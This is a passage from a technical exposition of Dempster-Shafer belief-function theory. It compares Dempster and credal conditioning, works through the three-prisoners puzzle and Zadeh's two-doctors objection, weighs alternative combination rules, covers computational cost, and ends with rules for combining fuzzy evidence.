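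*The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (Smets, 2013), also written in 1990, removes probability altogether. In the transferable belief model, a mass is a portion of belief that moves to a smaller set when further information justifies it. Smets regards the existence of a probability distribution on the answers as additional information, and says that anyone who accepts it should use bounds. Shafer agrees that the mathematics can stand alone but thinks that users need examples to calibrate their evidence, since someone has to decide whether a witness deserves 0.9 or 0.7.

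Pearl proposed a third description, in which Bel(A) is the ordinary probability of a definite event, that the evidence proves A. The evidence is represented by several logical theories, each a set of axioms with a probability attached, and Bel(A) is the total probability of the theories from which A follows. For the sensor, one theory has probability 0.9 and the axiom "pedestrian or vehicle", and the other has probability 0.1 and no axiom about the object. Pearl (1999) wrote in a mailing-list message, *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, that this interpretation had settled all his difficulties with the theory.

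It also gave him a reason to doubt the theory's usefulness. An engineer diagnosing a circuit wants the probability that a component is faulty, and a low probability of proving the fault may be a poor guide to whether to replace it. Shafer answers that the probability the engineer wants sometimes does not exist. He also finds "provability" misleading. If Betty is reliable, her report that a tree fell on his car proves that it did. But listening to witnesses like her throughout his life will not prove it 90% of the time, because they will usually talk about something else.

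### Denœux's two descriptions

Random fuzzy sets raise the same question. In his 2022 paper, Denœux does not assume an objective probability on the frame, and he denies that his belief and plausibility are bounds on "true" probabilities. Yet in his lecture of 14 July 2026, *Random fuzzy sets for uncertainty propagation*, he calls belief and plausibility "lower and upper probabilities", and he repeats the phrase when summarising random fuzzy sets.

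The statements need not conflict. "Lower probability" is Dempster's old technical term, and Denœux also uses it in the 2022 paper when defining the belief function of a random set. Cuzzolin explains the term by the credal-set theorem, which holds however the numbers are interpreted. The lecture also describes Bel as the extent to which the evidence supports a proposition. But because the lecture is about numerical models whose inputs may vary at random, it is easy to interpret "lower probability" as a bound on a frequency.

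Much of the work in such models is the same on both readings. For example, to pass an input X through a model Y = g(X), we map each focal set through g either way. The readings differ when we compare the numbers with observations. If 0.9 is a lower bound on a frequency and the long-run frequency turns out to be 0.8, the bound was wrong. But if 0.9 measures the support for a claim about one fixed constant, there is no frequency to compare it with. The readings also differ when we receive new information.

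### Two rules for learning that B is true

Suppose a completely trustworthy source tells us that the object on the road is not a vehicle. We have learned B, "pedestrian or other".

Dempster conditioning intersects each focal set with B, discards any that have nothing left, and rescales the remaining masses so that they sum to 1. It is a special case of Dempster's rule for combining two sources, in which one source is certain of B. The set {pedestrian, vehicle} shrinks to {pedestrian}, and the whole frame shrinks to {pedestrian, other}. The belief in "pedestrian" rises from 0 to 0.9. With the subscript D for Dempster, the general formulas are

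Pl_D(A | B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / Pl(B)

Bel_D(A | B) = [Bel(A ∪ not-B) − Bel(not-B)] / [1 − Bel(not-B)]

Credal conditioning applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the credal set and reports the lowest and highest results. With the subscript C for credal, the formulas are

Bel_C(A | B) = Bel(A ∩ B) / [Bel(A ∩ B) + Pl(not-A ∩ B)]

Pl_C(A | B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / [Pl(A ∩ B) + Bel(not-A ∩ B)]

The lower formula follows from writing P(A | B) as P(A ∩ B) / [P(A ∩ B) + P(not-A ∩ B)]. This ratio is smallest when P(A ∩ B) is as low as possible and P(not-A ∩ B) is as high as possible. One distribution achieves both by placing each focal set's mass in not-A ∩ B where possible, and otherwise outside B where possible. Fagin and Halpern prove that the result is again a belief function. They require Bel(B) > 0, which ensures that every distribution in the set gives B a positive probability.

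The sensor fails this requirement, because all the mass could lie on "vehicle". After we learn that the object is not a vehicle, the remaining distributions give "pedestrian" any probability from 0 to 1. The probability is 0 if, for example, the object is always a vehicle when the sensor works and always neither a vehicle nor a pedestrian when it fails, because learning that it is not a vehicle then shows that the sensor failed. Dempster conditioning excludes this possibility by keeping the sensor's reliability at 0.9. The philosopher Isaac Levi attacked this assumption, and Smets accepts that anyone who puts probabilities on both the source and the answers must justify it.

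Dempster and credal conditioning on B can differ only when some focal set lies partly inside B and partly outside it. An ordinary probability distribution has no such set, so both rules reduce to Bayes' rule. When there is such a set, Dempster conditioning puts all of its mass inside B, whereas credal conditioning lets any share of it fall outside. The Dempster interval therefore always lies within the credal one.

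In an example from Smets, an army camp has three posts and one guard. An officer chooses the guard at random from three soldiers. Soldier 1 always goes to post 1 or post 2, soldier 2 may go to any post, and soldier 3 always goes to post 1. An attacker sees that post 2 is empty. Dempster conditioning moves soldier 1's mass of 1/3 to post 1, which already has soldier 3's mass of 1/3, so the belief that post 1 is occupied is 2/3 and its plausibility is 1.

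The credal interval for the same proposition runs from 1/2 to 1. We get the lower end if soldier 1 always chooses post 2 and soldier 2 always chooses post 3. An empty post 2 then rules out soldier 1 and leaves posts 1 and 3 equally likely. Smets replies that nobody has supplied probabilities for the soldiers' choices, so the empty post is no reason to revise the probability that each soldier was selected. This is consistent, but it limits what the attacker can do with the number, because over many nights with post 2 empty he might find post 1 occupied only half the time.

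### The three prisoners

The best-known test of the two rules is an old probability puzzle. One of three prisoners, a, b and c, has been chosen at random for a pardon, and the other two will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. The jailer, who never lies, says "b". The puzzle is whether a should now raise his probability of a pardon from 1/3 to 1/2.

Fagin and Halpern describe each possibility by a pair, with the pardoned prisoner first and the named prisoner second. The four possibilities are (a, b), (a, c), (b, c) and (c, b). If b or c is pardoned, the jailer has no choice about whom to name. If a is pardoned, he can name b or c, and we know nothing about how he decides. The masses are therefore 1/3 on {(a, b), (a, c)}, 1/3 on {(b, c)} and 1/3 on {(c, b)}.

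After the jailer's answer, the only remaining possibilities are (a, b) and (c, b). Under Dempster conditioning, the first focal set shrinks to {(a, b)}, the second disappears, and the third stays the same. The two remaining masses of 1/3 rescale to 1/2 each, so the belief and the plausibility that a lives are both 1/2.

The event "a lives and the jailer says b" has belief 0 and plausibility 1/3, and the event "a dies and the jailer says b" has belief and plausibility 1/3. Given that the jailer says b, credal conditioning puts the probability that a lives between 0/(0 + 1/3) = 0 and (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2, which is the interval [0, 1/2].

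We can check this against ordinary probability. Let α be the probability that the jailer says "b" when a is the one pardoned. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a is pardoned is α/(1 + α) if the jailer says "b" and (1 − α)/(2 − α) if he says "c".

| Method | Chance that a lives, after "b" | Chance that a lives, after "c" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes, α = 0 (jailer prefers "c") | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bayes, α = 1/2 (jailer tosses a coin) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
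| Bayes, α = 1 (jailer prefers "b") | 1/2 | 0 |
| Dempster conditioning | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Credal conditioning | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |

The credal interval contains exactly the values that can result from some jailer's way of choosing his answer. Dempster conditioning gives the value for a jailer who says "b" whenever he can. Fagin and Halpern show that, in general, Dempster conditioning on B amounts to assuming that the process picks an outcome in B whenever possible. If the jailer had said "c", Dempster conditioning would also give 1/2, but this time the value would be for a jailer who says "c" whenever he can. No single way of choosing gives 1/2 after both answers.

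### The case against mixing them

Pearl objects that the interval vanishes without a reason. We know nothing about how the jailer chooses, either before or after the answer, yet Bel and Pl both become 1/2, as if we had precise information.

The puzzle also breaks a rule that he calls the sandwich principle. If learning B would give a proposition one degree of belief and learning not-B would give it another, its current degree of belief should lie between them. Here the belief that a lives is 1/3 now and would be 1/2 after either answer. Someone who acted on Bel would therefore pay to hear the jailer's answer, even though it would be useless.

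In Pearl's second example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter has no idea, so he will toss a fair coin. Neither result of the toss guarantees a win, so the belief that Paul wins is 0. If we learn that the sandwich is ham, one side of the coin guarantees a win, and the belief becomes 1/2. The same happens if we learn that it is turkey. Paul objects that if his chance is 50% in either case, it is 50% already. The masses encode that the coin is fair, but not that the toss is independent of the sandwich. Pearl shows that no belief function can include this independence and still express complete ignorance about the sandwich.

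Mixing the readings also causes problems with if-then rules. Suppose B has probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.7 if A is false. The probability of B is then between 0.7 and 0.9. Designers of expert systems commonly encoded such rules as pieces of evidence, with a mass of 0.9 on "not-A or B" and 0.7 on "A or B", and combined them. Without information about A, we can prove B only if both rules hold, which has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. This is below the minimum of 0.7 that the original probabilities allow.

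Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, distinguish two readings of a belief function. It can be a generalised probability, or it can represent evidence, which they understand as a mapping that turns one probability distribution into another. In the 1992 journal version, they argue that updating makes sense only for generalised probabilities and combination only for evidence, and that the known problems come from confusing the two.

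The road sensor example shows how much the two readings differ. Suppose the prior probabilities of pedestrian, vehicle and other are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Combining a mass function with a probability distribution multiplies each probability by the plausibility of that answer and rescales. The sensor's plausibilities are 1, 1 and 0.1, so the products are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.08, and "other" has a probability of about 0.29 after rescaling. The sensor's plausibility of 0.1 is therefore wrong as an upper bound on the probability of "other", but it is fine as a measure of what the sensor alone contributes.

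### Replies from Smets and Shafer

Smets largely agrees with this diagnosis. He complains that authors carelessly bring Dempster's rule of conditioning into a theory of probability bounds, and says that anyone who starts from bounds must explain why they do not use the credal formula. He defends his own use of Dempster's rule by arguing that the transferable belief model contains no probabilities to bound. *The Dynamic of Belief in the Transferable Belief Model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices* (2013), which he co-wrote, therefore justifies Dempster conditioning without using probabilities. It represents learning as a reallocation of masses and shows that the reallocation that commits us to the least gives Dempster's result.

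That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does not make 1/2 a sensible answer for prisoner a, whose pardon did depend on chance. Shafer argues that Dempster conditioning does not apply here. In the coded-message story, conditioning is legitimate because Betty picks her message without knowing the codes, so the message cannot be systematically misleading. The random choice of who is pardoned, by contrast, determines the answer itself, and the jailer's reply always leaves a among those who might live. The biased interaction between that choice and the reply breaks the independence that Dempster's rule requires. Shafer writes that the rule might be appropriate if the masses of 1/3 had come from the uncertain meaning of some message.

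He is less worried by the sandwich principle because it relies on conditional beliefs, which he thinks have a clear meaning only within probability theory. He concedes that if we know we are about to learn either B or not-B, and our belief will rise either way, it seems odd that it has not risen already. He adds, crediting Nic Wilson, that credal conditioning violates the principle too. In the prisoners puzzle, the interval widens whichever name the jailer gives, with its upper bound rising from 1/3 to 1/2.

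Another drawback of credal conditioning, which Pearl also points out, is that the order in which we learn things can matter. Take four answers a, b, c and d, with masses of 1/3 on {a}, {b, d} and {c, d}. If we learn "neither c nor d" in one step, the lower probability of a is 1/2. If we learn "not d", keep only the new Bel and Pl, and then learn "not c", it is 2/5. In every distribution that fits the original masses, a is at least as probable as b, but the bounds stored after the first step no longer imply this. Dempster conditioning gives 1/2 either way.

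Shafer replies that the loss comes from storing only bounds. If we keep the whole set of distributions and condition each one, the order of conditioning does not matter. He also questions whether the order should be irrelevant, since conditioning is strictly justified only under a protocol, a set of rules for what we can learn and when. Outside planned experiments we rarely have a protocol, so we must instead judge that nothing has systematically biased what we are told. He would like to state that condition more precisely, but says the only obvious way is to specify how chance selects the information, which would again require a protocol.

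## Dempster's rule and conflicting evidence

Dempster conditioning applies when a source is certain of what it reports, which most sources are not. Dempster's rule extends the same idea to any two independent pieces of evidence about one question. Critics have attacked the rule since the late 1970s because it can give startling results when the pieces contradict each other.

### Combining two sensors

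Denœux adds a second sensor to the road example. It reports that the object is not a pedestrian, and it works with probability 0.8. Each sensor either works or doesn't, so there are four pairs of interpretations. If the sensors are independent, we multiply the probabilities of the two interpretations in each pair and intersect the sets they allow.

| First sensor | Second sensor | Probability | What we then know |
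| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| works | works | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | vehicle |
| works | faulty | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | pedestrian or vehicle |
| faulty | works | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | vehicle or other |
| faulty | faulty | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | nothing |

The last two columns are the combined mass function. "Vehicle" now has belief 0.72, although neither sensor gave it any belief alone.

Suppose that the second sensor instead reports that the object is neither a pedestrian nor a vehicle. The two reports cannot both be right, so at least one sensor must be faulty. We therefore drop the case in which both sensors work, which had probability 0.72, and divide the probabilities of the other three cases by the remaining 0.28. This leaves a mass of about 0.643 on {pedestrian, vehicle}, 0.286 on {other} and 0.071 on the whole frame. The disagreement also lowers the probability that the first sensor works from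 0.9 to 0.643, and the probability that the second works from 0.8 to 0.286.

In general, for any non-empty set A,

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(A) = [the sum of m₁(B) m₂(C) over all B and C with B ∩ C = A] / (1 − κ)

κ = the sum of m₁(B) m₂(C) over all B and C that have no element in common

The degree of conflict κ is 0 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. If κ = 1, no pair of interpretations remains and the rule gives no result.

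The order in which we combine several pieces of evidence makes no difference, because the rule is commutative and associative. A vacuous mass function changes nothing. Contour functions simply multiply. An answer θ remains possible under a pair of interpretations exactly when both focal sets contain it, so

pl₁₂(θ) = pl₁(θ) pl₂(θ) / (1 − κ).

In the conflicting case, the plausibility of "pedestrian" is (1 × 0.2)/0.28, or about 0.714, and that of "other" is (0.1 × 1)/0.28, or about 0.357.

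Bayes' rule is a special case of Dempster's rule. Combining a probability distribution p with a mass function m₂ gives probabilities proportional to p(θ) pl₂(θ), where pl₂(θ) is the plausibility of θ under m₂. When pl₂ is proportional to the likelihood of some data, the result is the usual posterior with p as the prior.

### What independence means, and counting evidence twice

The rule requires that, before we compare the sensors' reports, knowing whether one sensor works gives no information about whether the other does. The reports themselves may be related, and usually will be, since both sensors look at the same object. Shenoy (2025), in *On Distinct Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, turns the requirement into a practical test that no piece of uncertain knowledge may enter the combination twice. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*,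 recalls Dempster's own example of a violation, the opinions of several people who draw on overlapping experience.

The error from double counting grows quickly. If two mass functions each put some mass w on the whole frame and the remaining 1 − w on the same set A, Dempster's rule multiplies their values of w. The first road sensor has w = 0.1. If we mistake a copy of its report for a second report, w falls to 0.01 and the belief in "pedestrian or vehicle" rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Counting the report a third time would raise the belief to 0.999.

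Shafer's remedy, which Shenoy endorses, is to separate what the sources share from what they don't. Suppose two recognition programs use one camera. The camera works with probability 0.95 and each program with probability 18/19, all independently, so each report is reliable with probability 0.9. If both programs report "pedestrian or vehicle", the shared report is reliable when the camera and at least one program work, which has probability 0.95 × (1 − 1/361), or about 0.947. Treating the two reports as independent would give 0.99. We could instead change Dempster's rule for dependent sources, but Shenoy points out that we would then need another rule for choosing among the variants.

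Sources often share a prior distribution too. *Why Dempster's Fusion Rule is not a Generalization of Bayes Fusion Rule* (Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues, 2013) finds that Dempster's rule agrees with Bayesian fusion only when the masses are ordinary probabilities and the prior is uniform or vacuous. A numerical case in Dezert and Tchamova's *Erratum of paper entitled On the Validity of Dempster's Fusion Rule* shows why the results differ. An answer has prior probability 0.2, and three sources give it posterior probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. Bayesian fusion multiplies the posteriors and divides out the extra copies of the prior, which gives 0.727. Dempster's rule, applied directly to the posteriors, gives 0.143 because the low prior enters three times. If each source supplies only its likelihood and we combine the prior once, Dempster's rule also gives 0.727. Dezert and Tchamova are right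 that nobody should apply the rule to posteriors with a shared prior, but its conditions for use already exclude such double counting.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. Two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first gives meningitis 0.99 and tumour 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and tumour 0.01. Their diagnoses agree only on tumour, which has a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict is 0.9999, so rescaling raises the weight of tumour to 0.0001/0.0001 = 1. The rule therefore makes a tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

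The result does not depend on the 0.01, and would be the same if one doctor gave the tumour one chance in a million and the other gave it one in three. Zadeh blamed the rescaling step. He wrote in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013), a paper from the 1980s, that its validity is open to question, particularly for probability distributions.

However, the example combines two probability distributions, and Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The first doctor assigns concussion a probability of exactly 0, and the second does the same for meningitis, so multiplying the probabilities and dividing by any prior that allows all three diseases leaves only the tumour. If both doctors are entirely trustworthy, the patient must have the tumour because the other two diseases are impossible. The problem is the zero probabilities. If each doctor moves just 0.01 from the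 favoured disease to the one previously ruled out, both Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule with a uniform prior give about 0.497 each to meningitis and concussion, and 0.005 to the tumour.

A second reply is that nobody should treat the doctors as infallible. Discounting, which Shafer introduced in 1976, allows for this. If a source is reliable with probability ρ, we keep a fraction ρ of each of its masses and move the rest to the whole frame:

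m′(A) = ρ m(A) for A other than Θ, and m′(Θ) = 1 − ρ + ρ m(Θ).

The road sensor's masses already have this form, with ρ = 0.9 applied to a report that is itself certain. The table shows the combined masses when we discount both doctors' reports equally.

| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Whole frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.000 |
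| 0.999 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.057 | 0.000 |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |

Doubting each doctor by just 1% lowers the belief in a tumour from 1 to 0.015. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects the idea that discounting beforehand can solve every problem with the rule, and we often do lack a record from which to estimate ρ. In this example, though, any reliability from 0.9 to 0.99 leads to nearly the same conclusion. Another defender of the rule, Haenni, also changed the doctors' inputs, and *DSmT* objects that this leaves Zadeh's original problem unsolved. But the agreement with Bayes' rule does answer the original problem, because it shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, which are implausible.

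The third reply is that the list of diseases may be incomplete. Smets proposed leaving the conflict on the empty set and treating it as a sign that the truth may lie outside the frame. In the doctors' example, the empty set would get mass 0.9999. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the frame, the doctors or the independence assumption is at fault. The difficulty also returns when a decision is needed, because Smets's model rescales the masses before turning them into probabilities, and the tumour would again get probability 1.

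### Other rules and their costs

Other authors handle the conflicting mass differently. Yager moves it to the whole frame. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade move each conflicting product m₁(B) m₂(C) to the union of B and C, reasoning that at least one of the two sources is right. Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, favour a rule called PCR5, which returns each such product to B and C in proportion to their masses.

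| Rule | Result for the two doctors | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster | tumour 1 | protection against a source that wrongly rules something out |
| Conflict left on the empty set | empty set 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 | a total of 1 on the listed answers |
| Yager | whole frame 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 | associativity, and what the doctors agreed on |
| Dubois and Prade | meningitis or concussion 0.9801, meningitis or tumour 0.0099, concussion or tumour 0.0099, tumour 0.0001 | associativity |
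| PCR5 | meningitis 0.49985, concussion 0.49985, tumour 0.0003 | associativity, and agreement with Bayes' rule |

Dubois and Prade's answer is probably the closest to what most people would conclude about the patient. The loss of associativity is serious, though, when reports arrive one at a time, because the result can depend on their order. Suppose one source is certain of a and two others are certain of b. Under Yager's rule, combining a with b first gives the whole frame, and adding the second b then gives certainty in b. Combining the two b's first and then adding a gives the whole frame, which represents ignorance. The other two non-associative rules also depend on the order in this example.

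The disjunctive rule replaces every intersection with a union, whether or not the sources conflict. It is associative, and it assumes only that at least one source is reliable. But if one source provides no information, the combined result contains none either, because the union of any set with the whole frame is the whole frame.

Denœux's cautious rule handles overlapping evidence rather than conflict. If a mass function leaves some mass on the whole frame, we can break it down in exactly one way into weights w(A), one for each proper subset A of the frame. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights from two sources, whereas the cautious rule takes the smaller one. Repeating the road sensor's report therefore leaves w at 0.1 and the belief at 0.9. The cautious rule is commutative and associative, but it also gives 0.9 for two independent sensors, where Dempster's rule gives 0.99.

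A less obvious drawback of the cautious rule, which keeps the smaller of two sources' weights for each set, is that a source with no information can change the result. Such a source has a weight of 1 on every set, but some mass functions have weights above 1. Smets interpreted a weight above 1 on a set A as a reason not to believe A. In Denœux's example, masses of 0.3 on {a, b}, 0.5 on {b, c} and 0.2 on the whole frame give {b} a weight of 7/4. Combining this mass function with a source that has no information replaces 7/4 with 1, which raises the belief in b from 0 to about 0.43.

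Nic Wilson's *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013), a conference paper from the 1990s, also gives a positive argument for the rule. It shows that Dempster's rule is the only one that satisfies two fairly simple assumptions about how evidence should combine. Anyone who prefers another rule has to reject at least one of these assumptions.

### The charge of dictatorship

Tchamova and Dezert argue that the fault does not depend on high conflict. In their example, the frame is {A, B, C}. The first source puts mass a on {A} and 1 − a on {A, B}. The second puts b₁ on {A, B}, b₂ on the whole frame and the rest on {C}. Dempster's rule returns the first source's masses unchanged for any values of a, b₁ and b₂, as long as b₁ and b₂ are not both zero. The second source has no influence, even though it is informative and assumed to be as reliable as the first, which Tchamova and Dezert call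 dictatorial power.

They consider the defence that the first source rules out C with certainty. Once C is gone, the second source's remaining masses support only "A or B", which adds nothing. They reject this defence because the first source has only partial knowledge, so its exclusion of C should count as provisional. I think that is a good reason to give C nonzero plausibility from the start. A mass function can express provisional exclusion by leaving some mass on the whole frame. With a = 0.6, b₁ = b₂ = 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 for the first source, the belief in C rises from 0 to 0.286, so the second source affects the result.

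Their paper then states as a theorem that the whole theory is contradictory. The argument is that two sources in total conflict would each possess the absolute truth, and the rule cannot combine them. But total conflict means that the assumptions "source 1 is right" and "source 2 is right" cannot both be true. A rule can give no result from impossible assumptions without being contradictory, just as Bayes' rule gives no result when the evidence has probability 0. *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, published the same year, concludes more mildly that the rule suits only certain situations, which still need to be identified.

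Two other criticisms compare the rule with ordinary probability. Brodzik and Enders (2011), in *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, study two conflicting bodies of evidence and find that the combined masses differ from the probabilities that the law of total probability gives. They conclude that we should not, in general, interpret the combined masses as probabilities, which Shafer and Smets would accept. Wang (2013), in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, first published in 1994, argues that the theory cannot consistently both treat probability functions as special belief functions and combine distinct evidence by Dempster's rule. Wang's criticism is harder to dismiss because it challenges the claim that belief functions extend probability theory.

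Defenders of Dempster's rule warn against using it without checking its assumptions. In his *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl quotes Smets's own warning that blind use "can be very dangerous indeed". Denœux notes that high conflict may indicate unreliable sources, dependence or a wrong frame, in which case the model may need revising.

Engineers can often learn the sources' reliabilities from data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*, use decision trees as the sources. They group past cases into clusters and examine the cases where the combined verdict was wrong. Within each cluster, a tree gains weight if it pulled these verdicts towards the truth and loses weight if it pulled them away. For a new case, their rule mixes a weighted average of the trees'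 masses with a cautious combination in the style of Dubois and Prade. The cautious combination makes up a share 1 − e^(−K) of the mixture, where K measures the conflict on a scale from 0 to 1.

The method's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged 85.78 across 16 datasets. It beat eight other belief-function methods and three gradient-boosting methods. Removing the learned weights reduced performance more than removing any other component, which suggests that knowing when to trust each source matters more than the choice of rule. The cautious part never gets more than 63% of the weight, even at maximum conflict, so the method still relies heavily on the average. It also needs past cases with known answers, which are missing from Zadeh's example of the doctors.

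### The cost of combining

On a frame with n answers, a mass function can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 focal sets, or 1,048,575 when n is 20. Intersecting every focal set of one such function with every focal set of another takes about 10¹² steps. Combining many simple sources can also be slow, because each one can double the number of focal sets. Pekka Orponen proved in 1990 that combining many mass functions by Dempster's rule is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of problems such as logical satisfiability. Nobody knows an efficient way to do that counting.

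There are several ways to reduce the work:

- Keep the focal sets few. If every source puts mass only on single answers and the whole frame, so does every combination, and n + 1 numbers are enough.
- Use commonalities. The commonality Q(A) is the total mass of the focal sets that contain A. Like contour functions, commonalities multiply, so we can convert the masses, multiply and convert back. With 20 answers, each conversion takes about 20 million steps using a fast algorithm.
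- Compute only the contour function, if relative plausibilities of single answers are all we need. This takes n multiplications per source.
- Sample. We draw an interpretation for each source, discard contradictory draws and count the rest. This is slow when conflict is high, since Zadeh's doctors would agree in only one draw out of 10,000.

Problems with many variables need a different approach. Denœux uses a standard medical example with eight yes-or-no variables, including smoking, bronchitis and the result of a chest X-ray. Together they have 256 possible states and about 10⁷⁷ sets of states, but each piece of evidence concerns only a few variables. If a variable appears in only one mass function, we can eliminate it before combining that function with the others and get the same result as eliminating it afterward. The fusion algorithm uses this property to eliminate variables one at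 a time. For each variable, it combines only the mass functions that involve it, then eliminates the variable from the result. The amount of computation depends on the largest group of variables the algorithm handles at once, and a good order of elimination keeps that group small.

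## Combining fuzzy evidence

Dempster's rule, as described so far, intersects ordinary sets. A report such as "X is close to 1.5" gives a fuzzy set instead. Since the α-cuts of a fuzzy set define a consonant mass function, we could convert two such reports into mass functions and apply Dempster's rule, but the result is usually no longer a fuzzy set.

### Two theories with different rules

Suppose a parcel comes in one of four sizes, and two trustworthy colleagues have seen it independently. The first calls it "mid-sized" and the second "fairly large". The first two rows of the table give membership degrees for these descriptions, using numbers from an example by Denœux.

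| | Small | Medium | Large | Extra large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Mid-sized" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| "Fairly large" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Product, rescaled | 0.1875 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.075 |
| Plausibility from Dempster's rule | 0.160 | 0.745 | 0.851 | 0.064 |

Expressed as consonant mass functions, "mid-sized" assigns 0.2 to {medium} and "fairly large" assigns 0.3 to {large}. These sets are disjoint, so Dempster's rule discards the product of the two masses, 0.06, and rescales the rest. The combined mass function assigns 0.149 to {medium}, 0.255 to {large} and the remainder to larger sets. Since {medium} and {large} are not nested, no fuzzy set corresponds to this result.

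Possibility theory has its own rules for combining two fuzzy sets into a third. Possibility theory and Dempster–Shafer theory could therefore describe the same evidence in compatible terms but combined it differently. This is why Denœux denies that the first is a special case of the second, even though every necessity measure is a belief function. He regards the theories as complementary, each suited to a different kind of evidence, and looked for one combination rule that covers both.

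### Multiplying and rescaling

The rule for two fuzzy sets F̃ and G̃ multiplies their membership functions and divides by the height h, the largest value of the product:

(F̃ ⊙ G̃)(θ) = F̃(θ) G̃(θ) / h

In the parcel example, h is 0.8, and the fourth row of the table shows the result. We rescale because possibility theory requires at least one answer to have degree 1. The height also measures how well the two reports agree, from 0 if no answer fits both at all to 1 if some answer fits both perfectly.

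Zadeh proposed two ways of intersecting fuzzy sets: taking the smaller of the two membership degrees or multiplying them. Both give the usual intersection for ordinary sets. But if two people independently say that X is "close to 1.5", and each report gives 1.75 a degree of 0.5, the minimum leaves that degree at 0.5 while the product lowers it to 0.25. The product suits independent sources, whose reports should strengthen each other, and the minimum suits sources that may be repeating each other.

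The product also has the advantage that the order in which we combine fuzzy sets doesn't affect the result, even if we rescale after each step so that the largest degree is 1. Suppose there are two possible answers, and three fuzzy sets give them degrees (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.2). If we use the minimum, combining the first two sets gives (1, 1), and including the third gives (1, 0.2). If we start with the last two, we get (1, 0.4), which doesn't change when we include the first. With the product, both orders give (1, 0.2), because each rescaling only multiplies the degrees by a constant, which cancels in the final rescaling. Denœux and Kreinovich (2024), in *Algebraic Product Is the Only "And-like" Operation for Which Normalized Intersection Is Associative*, prove that no other standard intersection operation has this property.

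### Weighting each pair of interpretations

Evidence can be doubtful as well as vague. Suppose the first colleague looked at the right parcel with probability 0.6, and the second with probability 0.7. A colleague who looked at the wrong parcel tells us nothing. As in Dempster's rule, we multiply the probabilities for each pair of interpretations, but we also multiply by the height of the combined fuzzy set.

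| First colleague | Second colleague | Probability | Height | Final weight | What we then know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right parcel | right parcel | 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.367 | the rescaled product |
| right parcel | wrong parcel | 0.18 | 1 | 0.197 | "mid-sized" |
| wrong parcel | right parcel | 0.28 | 1 | 0.306 | "fairly large" |
| wrong parcel | wrong parcel | 0.12 | 1 | 0.131 | nothing |

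The products of the probabilities and heights add up to 0.916, and dividing each product by this total gives the final weights. The slight disagreement between "mid-sized" and "fairly large" makes it a little less likely that both colleagues saw the right parcel. The probability of having seen the right parcel falls from 0.6 to 0.563 for the first colleague and from 0.7 to 0.672 for the second.

In general, suppose the first source has fuzzy focal sets F̃ᵢ with masses pᵢ, the second has G̃ⱼ with masses qⱼ, and hᵢⱼ is the height of the product of F̃ᵢ and G̃ⱼ. The combined mass function gives

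The combination gives F̃ᵢ ⊙ G̃ⱼ the mass pᵢ qⱼ hᵢⱼ / (1 − κ), where κ = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ hᵢⱼ.

If several pairs produce the same fuzzy set, we add their masses. This is the generalised product-intersection rule, which requires the degree of conflict κ, here 0.084, to be less than 1. It reduces to Dempster's rule when the focal sets are ordinary sets, since every height is then 0 or 1, and to the rescaled product when each source has a single fuzzy set.

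With infinitely many interpretations, integrals replace the sums, and we can often find the result by simulation. We draw one interpretation from each source, multiply the two fuzzy sets and keep the draw with a probability equal to the height of their product. Denœux's *Combining Random Fuzzy Sets via Rejection Sampling* (2026) uses this method, which statisticians call rejection sampling.

### Why partial conflict should count

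Weighting by height is known as soft normalisation. Yen proposed it for fuzzy focal sets with the minimum as the intersection, and Yager named it. Hard normalisation discards only the pairs with height 0 and keeps the other probabilities in proportion. *An Evidential Neural Network Model for Regression Based on Random Fuzzy Numbers* (2022) notes that both versions are commutative and associative and generalise Dempster's rule, so these properties give no reason to prefer one over the other.

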